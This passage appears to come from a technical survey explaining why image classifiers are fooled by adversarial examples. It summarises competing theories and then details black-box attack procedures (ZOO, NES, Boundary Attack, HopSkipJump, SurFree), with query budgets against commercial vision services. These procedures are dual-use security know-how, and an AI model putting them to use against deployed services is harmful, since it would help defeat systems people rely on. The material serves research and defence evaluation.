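The linear argument may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained for the same task all resemble one linear classifier, so a perturbation aligned with its weights fools many of them. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the RBF and maxout networks were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. The researchers concede that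 their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

### The score grows with the image too

Tanay and Griffin accept the formula εmn but reject the conclusion that more pixels make an image easier to attack. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the original score w · x also grows in proportion to n, so the attacker has a larger score to overcome.

Researchers used 3s and 7s from MNIST to test whether the mean squared error (MSE) needed to flip a classification depends on image size. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear classifier on each. Changing the classification of 99% of the digits took an L2 distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The corresponding MSEs are 0.027 and 0.024, which are almost the same even though the larger images have 51 times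 as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and add up the pixel values in the right half. To bring an image to the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which gives an MSE of 0.125. Anyone looking at the resulting image would also place it between the two classes.

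So a linear classifier in high dimensions isn't automatically fragile. Tanay and Griffin add that linear classifiers on MNIST fail differently from deep networks on photographs. The weights of an MNIST classifier that separates 3s from 7s look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. An attack subtracts this pattern from a 3 or adds it to a 7, and people can easily see the change. For deep networks on ImageNet, the perturbation is much smaller and looks like noise.

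### A boundary tilted towards the images

One explanation starts from the fact that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Picture the images as dots on a sheet of paper, and the decision boundary as a second sheet that cuts the paper along a line. The second sheet sorts the dots the same way whether it stands upright or leans until it almost touches the paper, because it meets the paper along the same line. But when it leans, a small step off the paper, in a direction where images hardly vary, is enough to cross it.

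If the boundary leans by an angle θ from upright, the distance to it from an image on the paper is multiplied by cos θ, and the minimal MSE by cos² θ. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the images' variance is a million times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images, but it cuts the minimal MSE for an image on the paper by a factor of 40.

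Ordinary training does little to correct such a tilt, since it barely affects accuracy. A weight penalty discourages it, which is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues needing larger perturbations to fool heavily penalised linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin conclude that the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, while weaker ones can result from trading robustness for higher accuracy.

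Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and evidence from deep networks is less favourable. Modas finds that deep classifiers strongly tend to ignore features that don't help to tell the classes apart, so the boundary should be far away in directions that carry no information about the class. The boundary could still tilt along directions in which images vary only a little but that variation is informative. Bell focuses on a related proposal, the "dimpled manifold" hypothesis of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021). On this hypothesis, the boundary runs close along the sheet of natural images and bends slightly around the training images to put each on its correct side.

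### Why random noise must be so much larger

If an image at distance d from a flat boundary moves in a random direction, only the part of the movement along the gradient brings it closer. A direction of length 1 has n components whose squares add up to 1, and by symmetry each square is 1/n on average. The part along the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√n of the movement's length. Reaching the boundary in a random direction takes a movement of roughly d√n, which has n times the MSE of the shortest perturbation.

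Noise sometimes moves an image away from the boundary, so a more exact comparison has to fix an error rate. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts the image along the gradient by a random amount with the same standard deviation, whatever n is. It flips the classification with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For p = 1%, d/σ is 2.33. The noise then has an MSE of σ², the minimal perturbation has one of d²/n, and the ratio is n/2.33², or n/5.4.

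| Image | n | Noise MSE for 1% errors, relative to the minimal MSE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 145 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 568 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 27,800 |

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the distance ratio grows as √n for linear classifiers. They also measured it for a linear classifier that separates 4s from 5s in MNIST. The average distance was 0.08 for adversarial perturbations and 0.97 for random ones that caused 1% errors. They had rescaled every digit to length 1, which doesn't affect the ratio. The squared ratio is 147, close to the 145 in the table. For two classifiers with curved boundaries, the squared ratio was 128 and 109.

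*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the proof to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. It also covers attackers who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. Their best perturbation is √(n/m) times as long as the minimal one, so its MSE is n/m times as large. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs about 100 times the minimal MSE, which can still be invisible on a photograph.

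They checked this prediction on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m between n/100 and n. The average distances were at most 10% above the predicted values. For m = 1, which is pure random noise, they give only an illustration on one photograph. In that case, the theorem also requires the boundary to be so flat that its radius of curvature is at least 5n times the distance to the image, which is more than 750,000 times for a 224 by 224 photograph. From plots of the boundary, they estimated that their networks meet the flatness condition for m around n/1000. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extend the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and the rounding of pixel values, and report that their bounds accurately predict the behaviour of deep networks.

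### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, do the same calculation in reverse, using the error rate in noise to find the distance to the boundary. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the boundary is flat, it lies 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 from the photograph. At 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is an MSE of 0.00000036, compared with 0.01 for the noise.

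For a given error rate in noise, the typical noisy copy is farthest from an error when the error region has a flat edge, by a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. At an error rate of 1%, the typical noisy copy is therefore at most 0.233 from an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Doubling that distance, which quadruples the MSE, requires cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to less than two in a million. Ford and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also test it with random noise, because if the defence hasn't reduced errors in noise, it probably hasn't moved the nearest error farther away either.

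The argument applies to one image at a time, so average error rates can be misleading. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained misclassified 5% of MNIST digits under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If every digit had that error rate and a flat boundary, the average distance to the boundary would be 0.3 × 1.64 = 0.49. The attack needed an average distance of 1.6. Part of the gap may come from a weak attack, but a few fragile digits probably also caused most of the errors. The argument also links adversarial examples to errors in noise without explaining why the classifier makes either kind of mistake.

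### Would any classifier have the problem?

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) extends the reasoning from noise around one image to a whole class. Its artificial task is to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any region that covers even a small share of the surface, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier gets 0.1% of the inner sphere wrong, a typical point on that sphere is at most about 3.09/√500 = 0.14 from an error, while two random points on it are about 1.4 apart.

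This holds for any classifier with that error rate, however it was trained. But the proof assumes that the points are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) make a weaker assumption. They treat images as points in a cube and require only that no class be packed too densely into a small part of it. Under this assumption, a perturbation of modest L2 distance causes a wrong answer for most images of at least one class. But recognisable photographs fill a minute fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and if their density is high enough, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images falls to zero.

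Human vision is the usual counterexample to a theorem that covers every classifier. People recognise photographs with few errors and generally keep naming the same object after a perturbation that fools a network. One reply is that people may also misclassify images very close to ones they recognise, but nobody can find those images because nobody can compute a person's gradient. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations do influence people, but only slightly. The simpler explanation is that natural images don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar view in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimating that concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10 is too weak to account for the failures of existing classifiers.

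### Patterns that are useful but fragile

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues gave a simple example of a classifier that is always right but easy to fool. Images in one class contain a vertical line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a. Images in the other contain a horizontal line, and every pixel is darker by a. A linear classifier can't detect the line's direction, but it gets every image right by adding up the brightness. An attacker can flip the classification by changing each pixel by a. For images of 2 by 2 pixels and a = 0.05, the MSE is 0.0025. A quadratic classifier that uses the line's direction is also always right, but flipping its classification takes an MSE of 0.125, which is 50 times as much.

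They conclude that a classifier is fragile when it is too inflexible for the task. On the MNIST 4s and 5s, an image had to move four times as far to fool their most flexible classifier as to fool the linear one. But deep networks are extremely flexible, and small perturbations still fool them. Flexibility allows a classifier to use the line, but nothing in training discourages it from also using the brightness.

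Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs are full of patterns like this brightness. They define a feature as any number computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true class, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation within the perturbation budget. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses both robust and non-robust features, and an attacker only has to change the non-robust ones.

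They tested this with a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. For each CIFAR-10 training image, choose a target class at random.
2. Perturb the image within an L2 distance of 0.5, an MSE of at most 0.000081, to make an ordinary network answer with the target class.
3. Replace the true label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

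A person would learn nothing about trucks from a perturbed image of a frog labelled "truck". The new network, trained on such images, classified 63% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% by chance. Accuracy was still 44% in a harder version, where all images of a class had the same wrong target and the visible object therefore consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

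The journal *Distill* published several replies in the same year. Goh showed that some robust features can leak into the perturbations when the targets are random, which makes the 44% the more reliable figure. Wallace trained networks on another network's mistakes, without any perturbation, and they too learned part of the real task. The original result may therefore come partly from one network copying another. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, but his result doesn't show how common these are among the examples that standard attacks find.

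### Features that share the same directions

A network's hidden layer can represent more features than it has units, as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Each feature i corresponds to a direction $v_i$, of length 1, in the space of the layer's outputs. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Reading off feature j then gives

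$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

where h is the list of the layer's outputs and $a_i$ is the strength of feature i. The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because most of the strengths are zero. An attacker can slightly activate many features at once, choosing them so that all their contributions have the same sign. This is the linear argument again, with hidden features in place of pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a familiar network, ResNet-18, as an example. It computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 numbers.

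Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was active. Networks with rarer features packed more of them into the 20 units and were generally easier to attack. The exception was a temporary drop in vulnerability when features shared a line in opposite directions. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced the number of features they represented and roughly halved the average interference.

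The evidence from real networks is indirect, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features, on ResNet-18 networks trained to withstand perturbations with L2 distances of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A distance of 5 is an MSE of 0.00017. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more resistant networks, which suggests less interference. In the last group of layers, a repeated gradient attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

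These results fit superposition as a cause, but they also fit Ilyas and colleagues' account. A network that learns to ignore fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall as a side effect. Linear classifiers are a bigger problem for the claim that superposition is the main cause. They have no hidden features to overlap, yet FGSM fooled one on 99.9% of MNIST digits. A defender could answer that those perturbations were large and visible, the distinction Tanay and Griffin drew.

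*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has a dimension orders of magnitude higher than that of the set of natural images people see as that class. A random point tends to be closer to a higher-dimensional set. For a flat set of dimension D in an n-dimensional space, only n − D directions lead away from the set, so the squared distance from a random point to the nearest member is about (1 − D/n) times the squared distance to a fixed member. If D is 99% of n, reaching the nearest member takes about 100 times less MSE than reaching a fixed one.

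Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen evidence of such oversized sets in 2014, when their maxout network assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98% of images of pure Gaussian noise. They could train a network to reject all such noise, but changing the noise by a single gradient step fooled it again. Adding examples of nonsense to the training data is therefore not enough to shrink the sets.

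### Where the accounts conflict

The main dispute is whether adversarial examples come from the geometry of image space or from the way people train networks. If concentration of measure were the cause, no training method could remove them without also removing nearly all ordinary errors. If the cause is tilting, fragile features or superposition, a better-trained classifier could in principle avoid adversarial examples, as human vision suggests.

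The accounts also disagree on the narrower question of whether the direction of the attack carries information about the classes. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker usually adds a real but fragile sign of another class. In the tilting account, the direction may carry almost no information. Nakkiran's reply shows that both can be true, for different perturbations. The linear and noise arguments are compatible with either account, because they describe how a nearby boundary behaves without explaining why training put it there.

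The accounts can also be compared by what they imply for higher resolutions. For a linear classifier with n input values and weights of roughly equal magnitude m, the minimal MSE is s²/(m²n²), where s is the score gap to overcome. For a fixed m, the effect of higher resolution on this MSE depends on how s grows with n.

| Account | Minimal MSE as n grows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed gap | falls as 1/n² | extra pixels don't raise the score |
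| Linear, gap grows as √n | falls as 1/n | contributions of the pixels partly cancel |
| Linear, gap grows as n | stays the same | extra pixels repeat the same information |
| Errors in noise | falls as 1/n | the error rate at a given noise level stays the same |
| Concentration | upper limit falls as 1/n | images don't become more densely packed |
| Fragile features | falls if finer detail adds fragile patterns | depends on the images |
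| Tilting | no fixed rule | depends on how far training tilts the boundary |
| Superposition | no fixed rule | depends on features per hidden dimension |

The enlarged MNIST digits followed the third row, as expected, because interpolation adds pixels but no information. The photographic networks in the previous section look more like the rows with 1/n, because their median L2 distances were similar at every image size. But the photographs, networks and number of classes also differed between image sizes, so resolution may not be the cause.

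Researchers could also tell the cases apart by measuring how much noise a classifier tolerates. Near a flat boundary, the noise MSE that produces a given error rate is proportional to n times the minimal MSE. The tolerable noise MSE should therefore be the same at every resolution if the minimal MSE falls as 1/n, and grow in proportion to n if the minimal MSE stays the same. Researchers could measure both the minimal MSE and the tolerable noise MSE by training one type of network on the same photographs at several resolutions.

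## Attacks that can only query the classifier

DeepFool, FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack all use the classifier's gradient. An outsider can't compute that gradient when a company sells image recognition over the internet and keeps the weights on its own servers. The minimal perturbation may be just as small for such a classifier, but the attacker has to find its direction in a space with as many as 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and flipping the classification with noise in a random direction takes thousands of times the MSE. Black-box attacks differ mainly in how much of the classifier's output the attacker can see while searching.

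| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | the scores or confidences of some or all classes | under 1,000 to millions |
| Decision-based | only the final label | about 1,000 to millions |
| Transfer | the weights of a substitute model | none, apart from any used to build the substitute |

The ranges are wide mostly because later attacks need fewer queries. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer) reports that early score-based attacks on ImageNet classifiers took hundreds of thousands of queries per image, and later ones fewer than a thousand. Decision-based attacks improved similarly but needed about ten times as many queries.

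### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate one entry of the gradient by moving one pixel value slightly up and then slightly down. *ZOO* uses the formula

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes pixel value i alone, h is 0.0001, and L is the sum of the squared L2 distance and the penalty, which the attack minimises. The penalty uses the logarithms of the confidences because a trained network often gives one class nearly all the confidence. If another class's confidence rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, it increases by only 0.0009, but its logarithm increases by 2.3.

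Each entry takes two queries. Inception-v3 has 268,203 pixel values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their entries with 256 queries and updates only those:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\,\frac{M_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

$M_i$ is a running average of the estimates for that pixel value, $v_i$ is a running average of their squares, and η sets the step size. This is the Adam optimiser applied to one pixel value at a time.

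For large images, ZOO first searches for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers to adjust, and enlarges it to fit the image. When progress stalls, the attack moves to 64 by 64 pixels and concentrates on regions where the perturbation has already grown. However, a coarse perturbation may not be able to flip the classification at all. If the 3,072 directions were random, the smallest successful MSE would be about 87 times the true minimum, according to the theory of Fawzi and colleagues. ZOO's directions are smooth patterns rather than random ones, so the actual ratio may be much lower.

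#### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixel values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds Gaussian noise to the image, subtracts the same noise from another copy, and compares the target class's confidence P in the two copies. With m pairs, the estimated gradient is

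$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[P(x+\sigma u_j) - P(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

Each $u_j$ is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and σ is 0.001. A direction that raises the confidence counts positively in the sum, and one that lowers it counts negatively. The attack then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount η in the direction of the estimate's sign and clips the result to within ε of the original:

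$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x + \eta\,\text{sign}(\hat g)\big)$$

The researchers used 50 noisy copies, or 25 pairs, for each step, which gives a very poor estimate of the gradient. If the score is linear near the image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/n), where m is the number of pairs and n is the number of pixel values. For Inception-v3 this is 0.01, so a step along the estimate raises the score by only about 1% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes 50 queries instead of 536,406, so the attacker raises the score about 100 times as much per query.

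The method made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen target class to 99.2% of 1,000 images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (an MSE of at most 0.0025). The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

#### Partial scores

Many services return only a few labels with their scores. If the target class isn't among them, the attacker can't see its score and so can't work on raising it. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a photograph of the target class. They change it in small steps towards the image they want to disguise, keeping the target class in the returned list, and use NES between steps to raise that class's score.

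This method can also be adapted for an attacker who sees only the predicted label, not the confidence scores. The program submits 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and uses the number classified as the target label as a rough confidence score. This works because an image far inside the target region keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge. With 50 copies for each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate, one step takes 2,500 queries.

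| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its confidence | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

The last row comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000. Hiding the scores raised the number of queries more than 200-fold, but the success rate was still 90%.

The researchers then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a varying number of labels with scores that aren't probabilities. They altered a picture of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and so an MSE of at most 0.01. The service still listed "snow" and "winter" among the labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this picture took about 20,000 queries. One picture shows that the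 attack is possible on such a service, but doesn't give a success rate.

#### Random search

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2019, estimates no gradient. Its L-infinity version starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε or −ε to the image. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε, with one random sign for each colour.
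3. Query the classifier, and keep the change only if the margin of the true class falls.

In symbols, with m for the margin and δ′ for the perturbation after the proposed change,

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta' \;\text{ if }\; m(x+\delta') < m(x+\delta), \quad\text{otherwise } \delta \text{ stays the same}$$

Square Attack uses one query to test each proposed change. The squares it modifies shrink as the search goes on, so it makes large changes first and fine corrections later. Almost every pixel value stays changed by the maximum allowed amount, ε, so the MSE is close to ε² throughout. The attack is therefore good for testing whether a classifier fails within that limit, but of little use for finding a minimal perturbation.

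### The Boundary Attack

With only the final label, an attacker at the original image learns nothing from small changes, because the label stays the same in nearly every direction. The Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced, avoids this by starting on the other side of the boundary and working back:

1. **Start with a wrong label.** For an untargeted attack, draw every pixel value at random until the classifier gives the resulting noise a different label from the original image. For a targeted attack, take any image that the classifier puts in the target class.
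2. **Step sideways.** Draw a random direction and scale it to a fraction s of the current distance d from the original. Then adjust the new image so that its distance from the original is still d. Submit it.
3. **Step inwards.** If the label is still wrong, move the image towards the original by a fraction q of the distance and submit it again. If the label is wrong here too, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
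4. **Adapt s.** Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, so reduce s. If half or more do, increase it.
5. **Adapt q.** Reduce q if too few inward steps succeed and increase it if too many do.
6. **Stop** when q has shrunk almost to zero.

Each successful step toward the original image multiplies the MSE by (1 − q)². If q were always 1%, about 690 successful steps would reduce the MSE by a factor of a million, which is roughly the ratio between the MSE of random noise and that of the perturbations the attack finds on ImageNet. In practice, q has to shrink as the image approaches the original, and the attack uses most of its queries to make tiny reductions in the MSE.

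On ResNet-50, the attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images when run until it stopped improving. DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes. But in one targeted example, the image already looked to people like an ordinary cat after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labelled it as a Dalmatian.

Although the attack takes random steps, ten runs on one photograph ended at only two perturbations, which were similar in size.

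Brendel and colleagues also tested the attack on two models sold by Clarifai, one that recognises more than 500 brands and another that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs to 100 by 100 pixels and gave the attack only the name each model returned. For a few images, the MSE was around 0.0000001, as on the ImageNet networks. For most it was between 0.001 and 0.01, or 8 to 25 grey levels RMS, and some of the altered images were slightly noisy. The researchers counted an answer of "none" as a success, which makes the test easier. They also chose the photographs themselves and reported no success rate. The larger MSE may mean that Clarifai's models were more stable, or that the search stopped further from the minimum.

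### Cutting the number of queries

The Boundary Attack throws away every rejected step. A rejected step still reveals that the boundary lies in that direction, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use this information to estimate the direction of the gradient. Each round of their attack, HopSkipJump, works as follows:

1. Search the straight line between the current image and the original by repeated halving, and stop just on the wrong-label side of the boundary.
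2. Submit B copies of this image, each with a small random change of length r in a direction $u_b$. Record φ = 1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is right. The estimated direction is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\varphi_b - \bar\varphi\big)\,u_b$$

where $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the recorded values. Subtracting it reduces the error when most copies fall on the same side.

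3. Move along the estimated direction, further into the wrong-label region. In round t the step is d/√t, and the program halves it until the label is wrong.

The next binary search returns the image to the boundary at a point closer to the original. B grows from 100 in the first round to 500 in the 25th because later rounds need more accurate estimates.

Chen and colleagues give the median L2 distance after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The table converts these to MSE, in millionths.

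| Network and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 48,000 | 38,000 | 2,900 |
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 7,700 | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2,500 | 1,800 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 100 | 14 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 9,000 | 6,800 | 49 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 630 | 35 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet with a chosen class, Boundary Attack | 51,000 | 46,000 | 11,000 |
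| ImageNet with a chosen class, HopSkipJump | 34,000 | 10,000 | 800 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier is a 20-layer ResNet, and the ImageNet classifier is a 50-layer ResNet. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median mean squared error after 1,000 queries was below 980 millionths, the most that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. After 5,000 queries, its median was almost 200 times lower than the Boundary Attack's. On MNIST, the two attacks ended with almost the same median, which suggests that both were close to the best they could find.

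On ImageNet, neither attack had converged. The lowest median mean squared error in the 2017 comparison was 0.075 millionths, for a ResNet-50, about one-sixtieth of HopSkipJump's result after 20,000 queries. Forcing a chosen class was far harder. Chen and colleagues note that a targeted search starts from an arbitrary photograph of the target class and may get stuck in a poor region.

#### Searching without an estimate

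HopSkipJump's best image doesn't improve while the attack tests its B copies to estimate a gradient. Maho and colleagues therefore designed SurFree, which doesn't use queries to estimate a gradient. It picks one random direction at a time and finds the best image that this direction allows.

The original, the current image on the boundary and the random direction define a plane. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on the line closest to the original lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. The attacker doesn't know the angle θ between the directions from the original to the current image and to the closest point. But along the circle from the current image, the label changes from wrong to right at the closest point, so the attacker can find that point with a few queries at different angles, followed by a binary search. The distance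 from the original falls from d to d cos θ, so the MSE is multiplied by cos² θ. An angle of 30 degrees cuts the MSE by 25%, and one of 10 degrees cuts it by 3%.

SurFree tries up to six angles, starting with the largest, on both sides. If none works, it draws another direction. It builds the directions from wave patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and makes the changes stronger where the photograph already has strong patterns. This reduced the mean L2 distance on ImageNet after 1,000 queries to 10.2, compared with 17.2 for directions drawn pixel by pixel.

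Maho and colleagues compared four attacks on a ResNet-18. GeoDA and QEBA estimate a gradient, as HopSkipJump does, but search only coarse patterns. The table gives the share of 350 images for which each attack reached an L2 distance of 10, which is equivalent to an MSE of 0.00066.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
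| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

SurFree's advantage is largest when the attacker can make few queries. QEBA overtook it at about 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA and 2.72 for SurFree. The MSE also varies widely between images. With 1,000 queries, SurFree reached an MSE of 0.0000054 on a photograph of a chickadee and 0.0012 on one of a warthog, more than 200 times as much.

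Maho and colleagues trace the main ideas behind these attacks to earlier attacks on digital watermarks, invisible marks that a detector looks for in an image. From 1997 onwards, researchers removed such marks by querying the detector, using binary searches and gradient estimates at its decision boundary. One watermark attack from 2006 is very similar to HopSkipJump.

### Gradient masking

Black-box attacks are also useful to people who have the weights, because some defences make the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary, an effect called gradient masking. A gradient attack then fails, and the classifier looks robust even though adversarial examples close to the original image still exist.

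Defensive distillation is the standard example of a defense that makes the gradient vanish. The developer trains a network with all its scores divided by a constant T before they are converted to confidences, then trains a second network, with the same division, to reproduce those confidences. The developer drops the division when the second network is in use, so the scores are T times as large. If T is 20 and the scores of two classes differ by 5 after division, they differ by 100 without it, and the computer rounds the leading confidence to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss then vanishes, as it did for the CIFAR-10 classifier with oversized scores that Croce and Hein attacked.

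Distillation reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate returned to almost 100% when Carlini and Wagner applied the same attacks to the network's scores instead of its confidences. The Boundary Attack needs no such change because it uses only the label, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant. On distilled networks, its median MSE rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST, and from 5.6 to 13 millionths on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 values fairly similar, though the second is more than double the first. The larger value is still an RMS change of less than one grey level.

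In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They distinguish three causes of masked gradients, and the table gives an example of each.

| Cause | Example | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
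|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong gradient | replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Random gradient | resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing gradient | cleaning the image with a generative model over many steps | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks stayed within an L-infinity distance of 0.031, an MSE of at most 0.00096. They still used gradients but computed them differently. If a step has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step to compute the scores and uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If a step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

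Black-box attacks help to show when a white-box attack needs repair. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so a white-box attack should never do worse. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading. One network, which encoded pixel values as rows of zeros and ones and used adversarial training, kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. A black-box attack using images made against a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, and the repaired white-box attack cut it to 30%. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or an attack that fails even when the perturbation can be any size.

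Masking can also defeat score-based attacks. If the confidences have rounded to 0 and 1, ZOO and NES get identical scores for two nearby images. Decision-based attacks avoid this problem but have trouble with randomized classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the image, and they had to make the binary search coarser because the label near the boundary kept changing. The attack still fooled the classifier on 82% of MNIST digits with 2,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

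A black-box attack that slightly outperforms a white-box attack doesn't prove that the network masks its gradients. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of digits with 50,000 queries, while one repeated gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%. The best white-box attacks did about as well as HopSkipJump, so the gap was probably due to the weakness of that gradient attack.

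### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model they control, then submits the resulting image to the real target. The attack works to the extent that the two models share the same weaknesses. Larger perturbations transfer better, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.

An attacker can get a substitute network in two common ways. Papernot and colleagues had the target label a set of artificial images and trained a network on those labels. This takes many queries before the first attack but none for each image afterwards. It worked on small tasks such as MNIST, but *ZOO* describes it as hardly workable for ImageNet. The other way is to use public networks trained for a similar task, which takes no queries. An image that fools several of them is more likely to fool another network.

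Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a specific wrong class, because two networks may both misclassify an image but assign it to different classes. Liu and colleagues made targeted images against a group of ImageNet networks, and only 18% transferred to Clarifai's service. NES reached 99.2% success against Inception-v3, but it used thousands of queries per image and attacked a different classifier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

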